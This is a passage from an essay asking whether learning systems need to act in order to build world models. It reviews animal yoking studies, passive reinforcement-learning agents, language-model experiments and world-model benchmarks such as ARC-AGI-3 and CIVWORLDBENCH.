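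I think training leaves a network with whatever helped it predict its data, in forms that suit its architecture. Sometimes this is a nearly complete representation of the board, as in the Othello network trained on random games. At other times it's a set of heuristics that work on familiar routes. Neither the copy view nor constructivism predicts this mixture, but it counts more against the copy view, because constructivists never expected a system without an action loop to keep the right differences.

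### From small networks to large ones

Most of these networks were small and learned about a single world, described with a vocabulary of a few dozen or a few thousand tokens. Large language models might keep more of the differences in the world, or they might have the same faults on a larger scale.

There is some evidence that large language models have the same faults. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues determined the whole arrangement, GPT-4 answered every question correctly. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 on treating equivalent clues alike, and the best of the eight scored 0.53.

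In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tried the orbit problem on three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They supplied 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. This is weak evidence about large models today, because developers have since released much more capable ones. The test also required the models to recognise that the numbers were forces, which is harder than knowing how forces work.

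Larger models may form stronger representations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that a linear representation of the board appears even in single-layer transformers and becomes stronger in deeper ones. Belief states also appear outside toy processes, but in a much noisier form, and ordinary text is a much messier source than a list of legal moves. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map from the best layer matched the ideal observer's belief states with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current hidden state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

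The most important difference between Othello and ordinary language may be what counts as a next token. In Othello, the only tokens are moves, so a disc that affects no legal move does not affect the next prediction. In ordinary language, somebody can ask what colour the disc on E6 is, or whether a lamp that has no effect on the counter's moves is on, and the next word then depends on the answer. Two states are equivalent for a language model only if no likely text would distinguish them, which is a much stricter condition than allowing the same legal moves.

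This pushes a large model to keep many differences that Othello-GPT could safely lose. How strong the push is for any one difference still depends on how often people write about it and whether the model could answer from a shortcut instead. For example, people mention a lamp's colour far more often than they describe how to recover from a wrong turn at a particular corner in Manhattan.

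## Learners that control their experience and learners that only receive it

Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks handled detours far better after training on random walks than on shortest routes, although neither network controlled which turns it was trained on. The content of a learner's experience therefore matters. Researchers use yoked experiments, the best known of which involved kittens, to test whether it also matters who produced that experience.

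### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around, and a mechanism carried the other in step with it, so that both got equivalent visual stimulation. The passive kitten could move its legs, but this did not affect where it went.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a pattern just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens could tell the shallow side from the apparent drop, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal's own movement is crucial for learning to guide itself by sight. Varela, Thompson and Rosch later cited the experiment in *The Embodied Mind* as support for the enactive view.

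A general reluctance to move can't explain why the passive kittens failed to react to depth. Hein and colleagues tested this explanation in 1970 by letting kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they were passengers. The same kitten then passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second.

In 1988, however, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that attention might explain the difference, since a passenger has less reason to look around. They studied kittens that couldn't walk around. Some watched toy cars, and others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. The kittens that paid more attention learned to distinguish depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their interest did not, so walking isn't necessary for this skill. But the kittens that watched the cars moved their heads a lot, which changes the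 view in ways that reveal depth. They therefore controlled part of what they saw, even though they couldn't control where they were. This makes Walk's result better evidence against the claim that walking is necessary than against the claim that action is.

In Held's experiments with people, participants who wore prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift when they walked around, but not when somebody pushed them in a wheelchair or when they controlled the wheelchair themselves. The last result is a problem for the view that control is what matters, because these people did control their movements. Held's explanation was that the feedback has to come from the kind of movement that needs correcting, in this case walking.

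Other laboratories often failed to find a difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s, psychologists broadly agreed that moving yourself helps but isn't essential. Irving Rock argued that movement matters only because it makes certain information available. If Rock is right, control helps a learner by providing better data, which fits easily with the copy view.

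Wexler's experiments on depth perception are harder to explain this way. His participants perceived the same ambiguous moving pattern differently depending on whether they moved their own heads, an experimenter moved them, or they moved a wheelchair with their hands. Wexler concluded that the details of the motor command affect what people see. This supports O'Regan and Noë's account of perception in people who can already see. It doesn't show that those people needed to act to learn to see, and a defender of the copy view could treat the motor command as one more clue about an ambiguous scene.

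### Children who can't handle objects

If children come to know objects by acting on them, as Piaget thought, a child who can't pick anything up should be slow to understand objects. Kopp and Shaperman (1973), in *Cognitive development in the absence of object manipulation during infancy*, described a boy born without arms or legs. Until he received an artificial arm at two and a half, he explored by looking and listening, and by batting and rolling things with his head and trunk. When they tested him at around age three, he performed at or near the level expected for his age on most measures.

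Piaget traced object permanence, the idea that objects are lasting, to children's own movements. In a larger group of 34 children with severe cerebral palsy, all quadriplegic from birth, 16 showed a high level of object permanence. The severity of their disability accounted for less than 15% of the differences in object permanence between the children. The youngest were only nine months old, so we can't tell how many of the other 18 would have reached that level later.

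Other studies of limb differences are less informative about Piaget. Mano, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Characteristics in Children With Congenital Unilateral Upper Limb Deficiencies*, found no significant discrepancies in cognitive level among ten children aged four to six. But these children lacked part of only one arm, and ten is too few to rule out modest effects. *Aberrant Auditory and Visual Memory Development of Children with Upper Limb Motor Disorders* compared 57 children with such disorders and 32 without. Between the ages of 8 and 11, those with disorders differed from their peers on memory tests, but motor function was not significantly related to intelligence. The memory difference could support Piaget, or the conditions that impaired the children's movement could have affected their memory too.

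Experience of acting may also influence how people think without making them more or less capable. In a virtual task that gave everyone the same means of acting, people born with limb differences solved physical problems as well as people born with two hands, but they thought for longer before acting and needed fewer attempts. Similarly, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without upper limbs can recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. The paper concludes that simulating an action with the relevant part of one's own body supplements other processes when recognition is difficult.

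These cases are good evidence that children can form the concept of an object without hands, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without acting. The boy without limbs pushed things with his head, and even a child who can't do that can usually choose where to look. Piaget's defenders can argue that this is enough action. If it is, the theory gives almost no basis for predicting which children will have difficulty, and no ordinary comparison between children can test it, because every child can act in some way that changes what they perceive.

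### Learning Atari games from another player's experience

An artificial agent can go through its whole training without an action loop. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted the kitten experiment for agents that play Atari games. An active agent played a game and learned from the results. A passive agent with the same design but different starting weights learned from the same data in the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it.

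Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that was enough for their partners. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents in a pair rated different actions as best in an average of more than 75% of game states.

To see how this can happen, it helps to know that each agent's network estimates the total reward that every available action will eventually bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. Suppose that in some position, moving left is really worth 10 points and moving right is worth 7:

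1. The active agent estimates 10 for left and 8 for right, so it nearly always moves left. The data contain many left moves and hardly any right ones.
2. The passive agent happens to have started with weights that give an estimate of 12 for right.
3. Training corrects its estimate for left to 10, but the data say very little about right, so that estimate stays near 12.
4. When the passive agent finally plays, it moves right and gets 7.

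If the active agent had overestimated right in the same way, it would have tried moving right, received 7 and corrected the mistake.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage of actions that the active agent seldom takes, combined with the passive network's tendency to overgeneralise from the actions it has seen to those it hasn't. One result supports the first cause: passive agents did better, relative to their partners, when the active agents chose random actions more often. Randomness in the game itself, which only repeated the previous action, made no substantial difference. Extra training on the same data made the passive agents worse, so too little training doesn't explain their failure.

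Overestimates of future reward could also plausibly explain the gap in performance, because these agents learn partly from their own estimates, so one overestimate can lead to others. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by training the passive agent on targets that the active agent had computed. The overestimates disappeared but most of the gap remained, which suggests that this feedback worsens the problem but isn't its main cause.

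The failure also occurred when both agents started with the same weights. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a single agent, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing while the copy trained on its games. Except in the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly, even though it started as a good player and the original played exactly as the copy would have at the start. As the copy's weights changed, its estimates for rare actions drifted, and nothing in the data corrected them.

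The explanation for these results gives control no role beyond its effect on the data. The active agent had an advantage because its own mistakes led it to collect the data that would correct them. A teacher who knew that the passive agent overestimated the value of moving right could have corrected it by adding some right moves to the record. So although the agents learned very different things from the same data, the results are weaker evidence than they first seem against the copy view's prediction that control won't matter when the data match.

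Both agents had estimates about the results of actions, but the passive agent's were less accurate. The experiment doesn't suggest that the passive agent's estimates lacked meaning, because the estimate of 12 could be wrong about moving right only if it was about moving right.

Constructivists might find more support in another experiment, in which the passive agent shared some of the active agent's layers. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent played, and when it trained only its last layer, it played as well as the active agent. This could mean that acting had produced a better representation of the game. Ostrovski and colleagues say instead that an agent with fewer layers of its own has less freedom to generalise wrongly. To distinguish these explanations, one could let an agent act but train only its last layer, on top of layers that a passive agent had learned. If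 it played badly, the passively learned representation would probably be the cause.

In a further test, each agent collected data by playing, and the passive agent trained on a mixture of its own data and the active agent's. The gap between them shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the mixture came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared when 50% did.

### Passive agents with an explicit transition model

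The Atari agents learned which actions were worth taking without having to predict what each action would do. An agent with a transition model, which makes those predictions, might do better from a fixed record, since a robot's arm moves the same way whoever controls it. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, handling objects and simple games. It used DreamerV3, which learns a transition model from data and then trains its policy, the part that chooses actions, entirely on sequences that model generates.

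Passive agents performed worse here too. In a maze, for example, the active agent reached the goal, but two kinds of passive agent got lost. One kind received the active agent's data in the original order, and the other had the full record from the start. The active agent had visited the places on its route a median of 650 times during training. The record contained a median of 54.5 and 37 visits to the places on the two passive agents' routes.

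Chen and colleagues explain how the passive agents ended up in unfamiliar places. Suppose the transition model wrongly predicts a gap in a wall. The policy learns to head for the gap, because imagined journeys through it reach the goal quickly. An active agent soon bumps into the wall and its model learns from the collision, but a passive agent keeps practising the shortcut in imagination. During the test, the passive agent ends up in places poorly covered by the model's training data, where bad predictions lead to more bad moves.

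An inaccurate model explained only part of the passive agent's poor performance. When Chen and colleagues gave a passive agent the active agent's transition model at every step of training, its performance still suffered, slightly in some tasks and a lot in others. So two agents can have the same knowledge of what actions do and still differ in how well they use it. Constructivists therefore can't conclude from a performance gap alone that active and passive learners have different models of the world.

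The best evidence about control comes from changing the data that passive agents learn from. Chen and colleagues had an active agent collect data by seeking out situations in which several versions of its model disagreed, rather than by pursuing the task. Passive agents that received these data in the original order now did about as well as the active agents in most tasks, and those that had all the data from the start generally did better. The passive agents benefited even though the explorer had chosen the data to suit its own uncertainty, not theirs.

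However, exploration also filled the data with experience irrelevant to the task. On two of the harder tasks, making a four-legged robot run and moving an object by picking it up and placing it, agents trained only on exploration data did much worse than agents trained on data collected while pursuing the task. Mixing the two kinds of data worked better for the running robot. Passive agents did worse when trained only on data from skilled performance, which fits the taxi results.

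When the passive agents collected an extra 10% of data by acting, they generally matched the active agents. Chen and colleagues then had the agents collect extra data only when the transition model's prediction error on their latest test runs exceeded 1.35 times its error on the stored data. Each time it did, the agent collected another 2,000 steps of experience. This achieved similar performance with only 5.67% extra data on average.

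That procedure depends on system-detectable error, which Bickhard considers essential to learning. The agent has to act to detect these errors, because it can't learn from a record of another agent's journeys where its own policy will take it. This is a good practical reason to let a learner act and observe the results, but what the agent learned from the record could still be knowledge.

### Rewards that follow a language model's answers

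Yoked experiments on animals pair two different individuals, such as two kittens or two dogs, so an event that comes at a good moment for one may come at a bad moment for the other. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, avoided this problem by starting with two identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B.

Schulz based the design on Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's 1967 experiment with dogs. One dog in each pair could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel. Its partner received the same shocks but could not stop them. The next day, dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned to escape new ones by jumping over a barrier, while most of their partners did not. Schulz asked whether control over rewards would likewise affect how quickly a language model learned something new, which he calls its plasticity.

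In the first experiment, each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. The copy with control had a 90% chance of a reward if it answered B and then A, and a 10% chance after any other pair of answers. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order no matter what it answered. Answering B first also carried a small penalty, which represented the effort of pressing the panel. After 64 training rounds of eight games each, both copies learned a similar game with new symbols. Schulz cleared the prompt and reset the training algorithm's memory, so only the weights could carry anything over.

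The table gives the difference in how much the copies improved while learning the new game, in percentage points of expected reward after costs.

| Comparison | Difference in improvement |
|---|---|
| Control vs yoked, first eight pairs | 4.02 |
| Control vs yoked, eight newly trained starting models | 3.02 |
| Control vs yoked, four starting models about three times larger | 3.90 |
| Control vs no reward training | 3.81 |
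| Yoked vs no reward training | 0.56 |
| Trained to imitate the controlling copy's answers vs no reward training | 3.35 |

The copy with control learned faster in all of the first eight pairs. On average, it learned faster even for target answers that had never been rewarded, including two on which it had started behind. Both copies reached about the same level after 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned the new game but not how well they eventually played it.

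The yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training, so having control helped one group more than lacking it harmed the other. Being passengers, by contrast, seems to have set the kittens back. In Hein and colleagues' follow-up, kittens that had been passengers and then got a chance to walk took longer to learn a simple visual response than kittens that had always walked.

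The last row of the table matters most for constructivism. By the end of training, the copies with control had answered B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for the yoked copies. Schulz therefore trained further copies to imitate the answers of the controlling copies, without the reward for each game. These imitators got 3.35 of the 3.81 points, or 88% of the benefit, although they controlled nothing and learned from a record, as a text-only model does. So most of the advantage could have come from practising consistent answers.

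The second experiment removed this difference in what the copies practiced. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, and both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same ones. Two of every eight games had the answers B then A. One copy received rewards for those two games, while the other received rewards for two games picked without regard to the answers. The new task required three answers in a row, with three options for each. The probability of giving the right sequence rose by 8.67 points more for the copy whose rewards followed its answers, and that copy had the advantage in all 16 pairs.

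This effect is large and consistent, but "control" is a misleading word for its cause. Schulz accepts that neither copy chose its answers, and uses the word as researchers on animal learning do, for any case in which rewards depend on what the learner does. In the sense relevant to the dispute over constructivism, though, both copies were passive. They also received different data, because one record contained a rule connecting answers to rewards and the other didn't. The copy view is consistent with a network learning more from a record that contains a rule.

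The size of the effect may also have less interesting explanations. Both copies had learned to answer B then A before the experiment, so rewards for that answer reinforced what they knew, while rewards for random answers often pushed against it. The copy with the rule also started the new task 2.92 points ahead. Schulz subtracted this head start, but a higher starting point can still change how quickly a probability rises. He leaves open whether rewards need to follow the answers, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect.

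Schulz didn't test what the networks represent. He didn't probe the copy with control for an encoding of the game's rule, or edit its activations to see whether such an encoding affected its answers. He did find evidence that the advantage in the first experiment depended on a difference in how sensitive the two copies' answers were to changes in their weights. He measured this sensitivity for each copy and used it to simulate the new training in advance. The simulation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points for the four target answers, and the real ones were 3.27 to 5.39. When he gave both copies the same sensitivity but kept their different starting answers, the predicted advantage almost vanished.

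So two networks can give similar answers now but respond differently to the same lesson. The cause might be a change in the networks' representations, or a change that only makes some answers easier to adjust. The experiments also used small models, simple button games and training that changed only part of each network, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

### Trying the wrong button

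Some agents built from language models learn by imitating experts, and so never see what would have happened if they had done something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, gave such agents some experience of acting before any training on rewards. Suppose an expert is booking a flight on a website. At each step, the model proposes alternatives to what the expert did, such as entering an invalid date. A program carries them out and records what happens, in this case an error message. The researchers tried two ways of learning from these records:

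- **Predicting the result.** The model first learns to predict the next page from the current page and the action, and then learns to imitate the expert. In effect, the first stage trains a transition model inside the same network that will later choose the actions.
- **Explaining the difference.** The model sees the results of the expert's action and of its own alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

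They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, including online shopping, travel planning and simulated household tasks. Both methods beat imitation alone in all 24 combinations of model and environment. Predicting results raised the smallest model's success at shopping from 41.8% to 60.2%, and explaining differences raised the largest model's success at travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%. But in a task that involved searching for answers to questions, some gains were below one point.

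The results of the actions seem to have mattered. When the largest model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, its success rate at shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training it to prefer the expert's actions to its own alternatives, without showing it the results, raised its success rate to 53.1% before the training became unstable. Training it to predict the results raised the rate to 58.6%.

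This appears to conflict with Singhal and colleagues' finding at NVIDIA that an agent did better when its training penalty left out the tools' responses. The results might differ because Zhang and colleagues taught the model to predict results in a separate stage before it learned to imitate the expert, and because their records included many actions that no expert would take. It is too early to conclude that learning a transition model always helps an agent, or that it never does.

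In the three environments where Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning afterwards, the early-experience agents, which had learned from their own alternative actions, also performed better than agents that had only imitated experts. Both groups received the same amount of reinforcement learning.

Even so, the experiment doesn't separate acting from receiving a record of the action. The agents with early experience had information that the imitators lacked, and it might have helped them no matter who had produced it. In the method based on predicting results, the model learns by predicting the next token of a written record. A second model could train on the same record without taking any of the actions, just as AliceAI's base model trained on records of a related model at work. If the second model learned as much, the benefit would come from seeing what mistaken actions lead to.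 If it learned less, that might be because the first model's alternatives reflected its own mistakes, which the second model might not share.

### A fair comparison between a base model and its successor

Comparing a text-only model's representations with those of the same model after reinforcement learning does not isolate the effect of acting, because reinforcement learning gives the model new data and a different kind of feedback as well as control over what it sees. Schulz notes the same problem in studies that changed both the data and the training method. Those studies found that training a model on rewards for its own answers erases less of what it had already learned than training it on fixed answers does.

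A fairer comparison would involve three networks. The first is the text-only model. The second is a copy of it trained further by acting, for example in a simulated warehouse where some doors lock behind the agent. The third is another copy, trained to predict the full written record of the second one's training, including every failed action and its result. Researchers could then probe each network to see whether it encodes which doors lock, and edit that encoding to see whether the network's plans change.

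If the third network had the same usable transition model as the second, control would have mattered only because of the data it produced. If only the second had one, that would support the constructivist prediction, though the difference between learning from rewards and learning from tokens could also explain the result. To check that, researchers could train a fourth network on the second network's actions and rewards, using the same update rule but never letting it choose an action. The Atari results suggest that this network would play badly, so they would also have to check whether it lacked the transition model or had one and used it badly, as some of Chen and colleagues' passive agents did.

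## Tests in which a model must find things out by acting

Comparing the networks trained on the simulated warehouse would show what each had learned about that warehouse's doors, but not whether any of them could work out how the doors behave in a new warehouse, where they lock for a different reason. If the copy view is right, a system that learned from records should be able to explore an unfamiliar place and correct its expectations, provided its model is good enough. If the constructivist view is right, it should need experience of acting to do this.

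### What a good test needs

If you ask a language model what happens when you pour boiling water into a cold glass, it will probably answer that the glass may crack. So many people have written this down that you can't tell from the answer whether the model could have found it out itself.

A model can be familiar with a kind of puzzle even if the test puzzles themselves are secret. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the official test puzzles private for the first two versions of ARC-AGI, its series of reasoning tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3, while solving one of these puzzles, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI uses the same numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the numbers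 nor the benchmark. The Foundation concluded that the model had learned a lot from ARC material.

A question also leaves the learner less to find out, because whoever writes it decides what information to include. In the braking example, a network could give good advice only if its input included the hazards, whereas a driver has to realise that the hazards are worth noticing. A single answer also can't show what a model does after getting something wrong.

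A good test would therefore use rules that nobody has written about and let the learner choose its own experiments. It would score how well the learner later uses what it found out, since a lucky series of moves can succeed without the learner knowing why. It would also include a matched learner that only watches, as in a yoked control. Without that comparison, a high score would show that a system can find things out, but not that its own actions helped it do so.

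### Exploration without a goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure called WorldTest that meets all of these conditions except the last. The learner first explores a small world without a goal or reward. It can restart the world at any time and chooses when to start the test. It is told what type of task is coming but not the details.

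Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this procedure to 43 grid worlds, which include simulations of growing plants and a version of the game Nim. Each world has three tasks:

- The learner watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- It acts in the world until one of the rules changes, then reports the first step at which the change showed.
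- It brings part of the grid into a target arrangement, without being able to restart.

The second task almost directly tests system-detectable error, because the learner can spot the change only by comparing what happened with what it expected.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. People did better than the models in every world and on every type of task. The size of the gap is less certain, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt.

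The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. People used about an eighth of their distinct actions on restarting and another eighth on waiting, while every model used less than 7% on the two combined. Claude Sonnet 4 never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done. These are sensible ways to separate the effects of your actions from changes that would have happened anyway. If you wait and the plant still grows, your last click probably didn't cause the growth. But Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown restarting caused the better scores.

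The models also tended to keep predicting from a rule they had learned, even when they detected that the test contradicted it. Bickhard's argument about learning requires an error to change what the system does next, and here it often didn't.

This is also awkward for constructivists, because all five models had been through reinforcement learning on their own outputs. If acting teaches a system how to experiment, that training should have taught them more than it did. A constructivist could reply that solving mathematics problems for a reward is poor practice for exploring an unfamiliar world. That may be right, but then an action loop isn't enough, and the theory has to specify which kinds of action help.

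More expensive models did better in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18. Warrier and colleagues took this as a sign of limits that more computing wouldn't remove, but 2026 results on a similar test give some reason to doubt that interpretation.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared programs that solve the games, and considered two games too similar if one program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate programs.

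Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so the score depends partly on later uses of that knowledge. It also depends on how few actions the player needs:

level score = (actions a typical person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where a person took 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Trying everything therefore earns almost nothing. The score has an upper limit, and harder levels count for more.

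The table shows how quickly scores rose on games the Foundation hasn't published. The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | With its reasoning kept |
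|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In the other, its private reasoning from earlier moves stays available, and the software compresses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the second set-up for Astra's near-perfect result. But this set-up only preserves what the model has already worked out and gives it no information about the games. A player who forgot their reasoning after every move would struggle too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*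 (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6, which solved all six levels of one game with the second set-up. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra's notes contain something much like a transition model. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several moving parts, which control changed each one, and the order in which it planned to extend or retract them. In another test, where it could also write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one more to check its predictions against what happened. Drescher's schemas have the same parts (a context, an action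 and a result), though Astra started with far more knowledge than Drescher's program did.

Zeng and colleagues required models to follow this procedure. Their harness, Schema, is named after Kant's term for a rule that connects concepts with perception. It has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the published games without the harness and 95.4% with it. The second score is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Even so, the improvement suggests that the model could already find out the rules but often failed to check its guesses unless made to.

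Scores on the published games are generally weaker evidence. Liew (2026) argues in *Explore Before You Solve* that simple strategies such as repeating one action can get through all 25 games, so they can't distinguish good exploration from crude tricks. But Liew's own random agent scored zero, which weakens this criticism. A more basic problem is that anyone can study these games in advance. The Foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

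The low scores in March are also poor evidence that language models couldn't learn by acting. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five published ARC-AGI-3 games, which kept as much of the logic as possible but replaced the grids with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, though it had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the unpublished games are different and harder, and the conversion to text also removed some spatial reasoning. Still, some of the original difficulty may have come from reading the grid.

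Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, grants that Astra builds and uses symbolic world models and asks how robust this ability is. The question is fair because the games have fixed rules and no randomness. The results still refute the claim that a system built on a language model can't learn unfamiliar rules by experiment, but not the narrower claim that a text-only model can't, because all the models in the table were also trained by acting. The Foundation also warns that a developer could train a model on many imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, and nobody outside the companies can see how much such practice each model has had.

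### Predicting what an action will do

Watching may be enough to learn what actions do in a familiar environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded GPT-4o acting in text environments, including simulated household tasks, science experiments and an online shop. They then trained two base models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's reply to each action. Neither model acted in these environments itself. The penalty covered the environment's replies, which NVIDIA's researchers had left out of theirs.

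The smaller model predicted the exact reply 99.9% of the time for household tasks and 98.6% for science experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the larger models that received only three examples in their prompts, scored 77.0% and 73.1%. Part of this gap comes from wording, because a prompted model can predict the right result but phrase it differently.

A more useful test was whether an agent could plan inside the trained model. Several agents carried out tasks in the model, and the researchers then replayed their actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 62% for agents that acted only in the real environment. In the online shop, where search results are hard to predict, the replayed actions succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 30%.

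So two models that learned only from recordings, without acting, acquired usable transition models, at least for well-structured worlds. This is some of the best evidence against the view that a system has to act to learn what actions do. It doesn't show that the models could discover anything new, because the tests used the same environments as the recordings. For the household and science tasks, the models also received a full description of the starting state.

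*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that process images and text on recordings of a robot doing household chores. The test has 8,972 questions of two types. In the forward type, the model sees the first image and a list of actions in the right order, and must put the later images in order. In the inverse type, it sees the images in order and must put the actions in order. The table gives the percentage of neighbouring steps each model got right.

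| | Forward, 3 steps | Forward, 10 steps | Inverse, 3 steps | Inverse, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 47 | 86 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 37 | 88 | 57 |
| People | 94 | 95 | 92 | 96 |

Models were generally better at inferring the action from its effects than at predicting the effects, and the gap was larger for long sequences. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are better at reasoning in text about what has happened than at imagining what will happen. This fits the constructivist idea that a passive learner can explain events without being able to predict the results of acting. But the inverse questions may just be easier to read. If one image shows a closed fridge and the next an open one, the model can look for "open the fridge" in a short list. For forward questions, it has to compare many images.

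ENACT also found a bias towards human bodies. Models did better on actions by the right hand than by the left, and GPT-5 mini did worse when the camera's position or lens differed from human vision. The models have no bodies, and they seem to have learned the viewpoint of the people who took and appear in their training images, much as "mine" in Othello-GPT referred to whichever player was about to move. A constructivist would expect a system's own body to shape what it knows about actions, but other people's bodies seem to have shaped what these models know.

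### Forecasting the effect of a change

Neither of these tests separates seeing an action from setting something from outside. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, do this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. The game's own programs play every side, and the language model reads reports of what has happened. Some questions ask it to forecast the rest of the game, and others ask about hidden facts, such as which civilization is most aggressive. The intervention questions work like this:

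1. The researchers save a game and let it run on unchanged.
2. They go back to the saved game, make one edit, such as changing the amount of money in a treasury, and let it run again.
3. The language model forecasts the results with and without the edit.
4. The researchers compare the predicted difference, d̂, with the real one, d.

The score for the size of the effect is

capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

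Capture is 1 for a perfect set of forecasts and 0 for a model that always predicts no effect. Suppose two edits raise a civilization's score by 10 and 2 points, and a model predicts 20 and 6. It got the direction right both times, but its errors total 14 and the real effects total only 12, so its capture is about −0.17, which is worse than if it had predicted no effect.

Ten of the eleven models did better than chance on the direction of the effects, but with the full reports all eleven had negative capture scores. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for real edits as for placebo edits, which should have made almost no difference to the results.

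Models that forecast well didn't always understand the game. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities when nobody interfered, but it ranked the civilizations' hidden traits no better than chance. In another test, four of the models advised another model on its plans. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but its advice lowered the estimated score, while advice from Sol and Opus raised it.

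This is good evidence for Goddu, Noë and Thompson's distinction between predicting a sequence and knowing what would change it, but weaker evidence for their claim about where such knowledge comes from. All eleven models were finished reasoning models, trained by acting as well as on text, and that training hadn't given them this ability either. More information did help. Sol's capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had analysis tools and a manual containing the game's rules and regularities from other games. Randomness in the game limited the highest possible score to about 0.39. The design doesn't separate the effect of the manual from that of the tools, but neither gave Sol a chance to play.

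### Recall and learning

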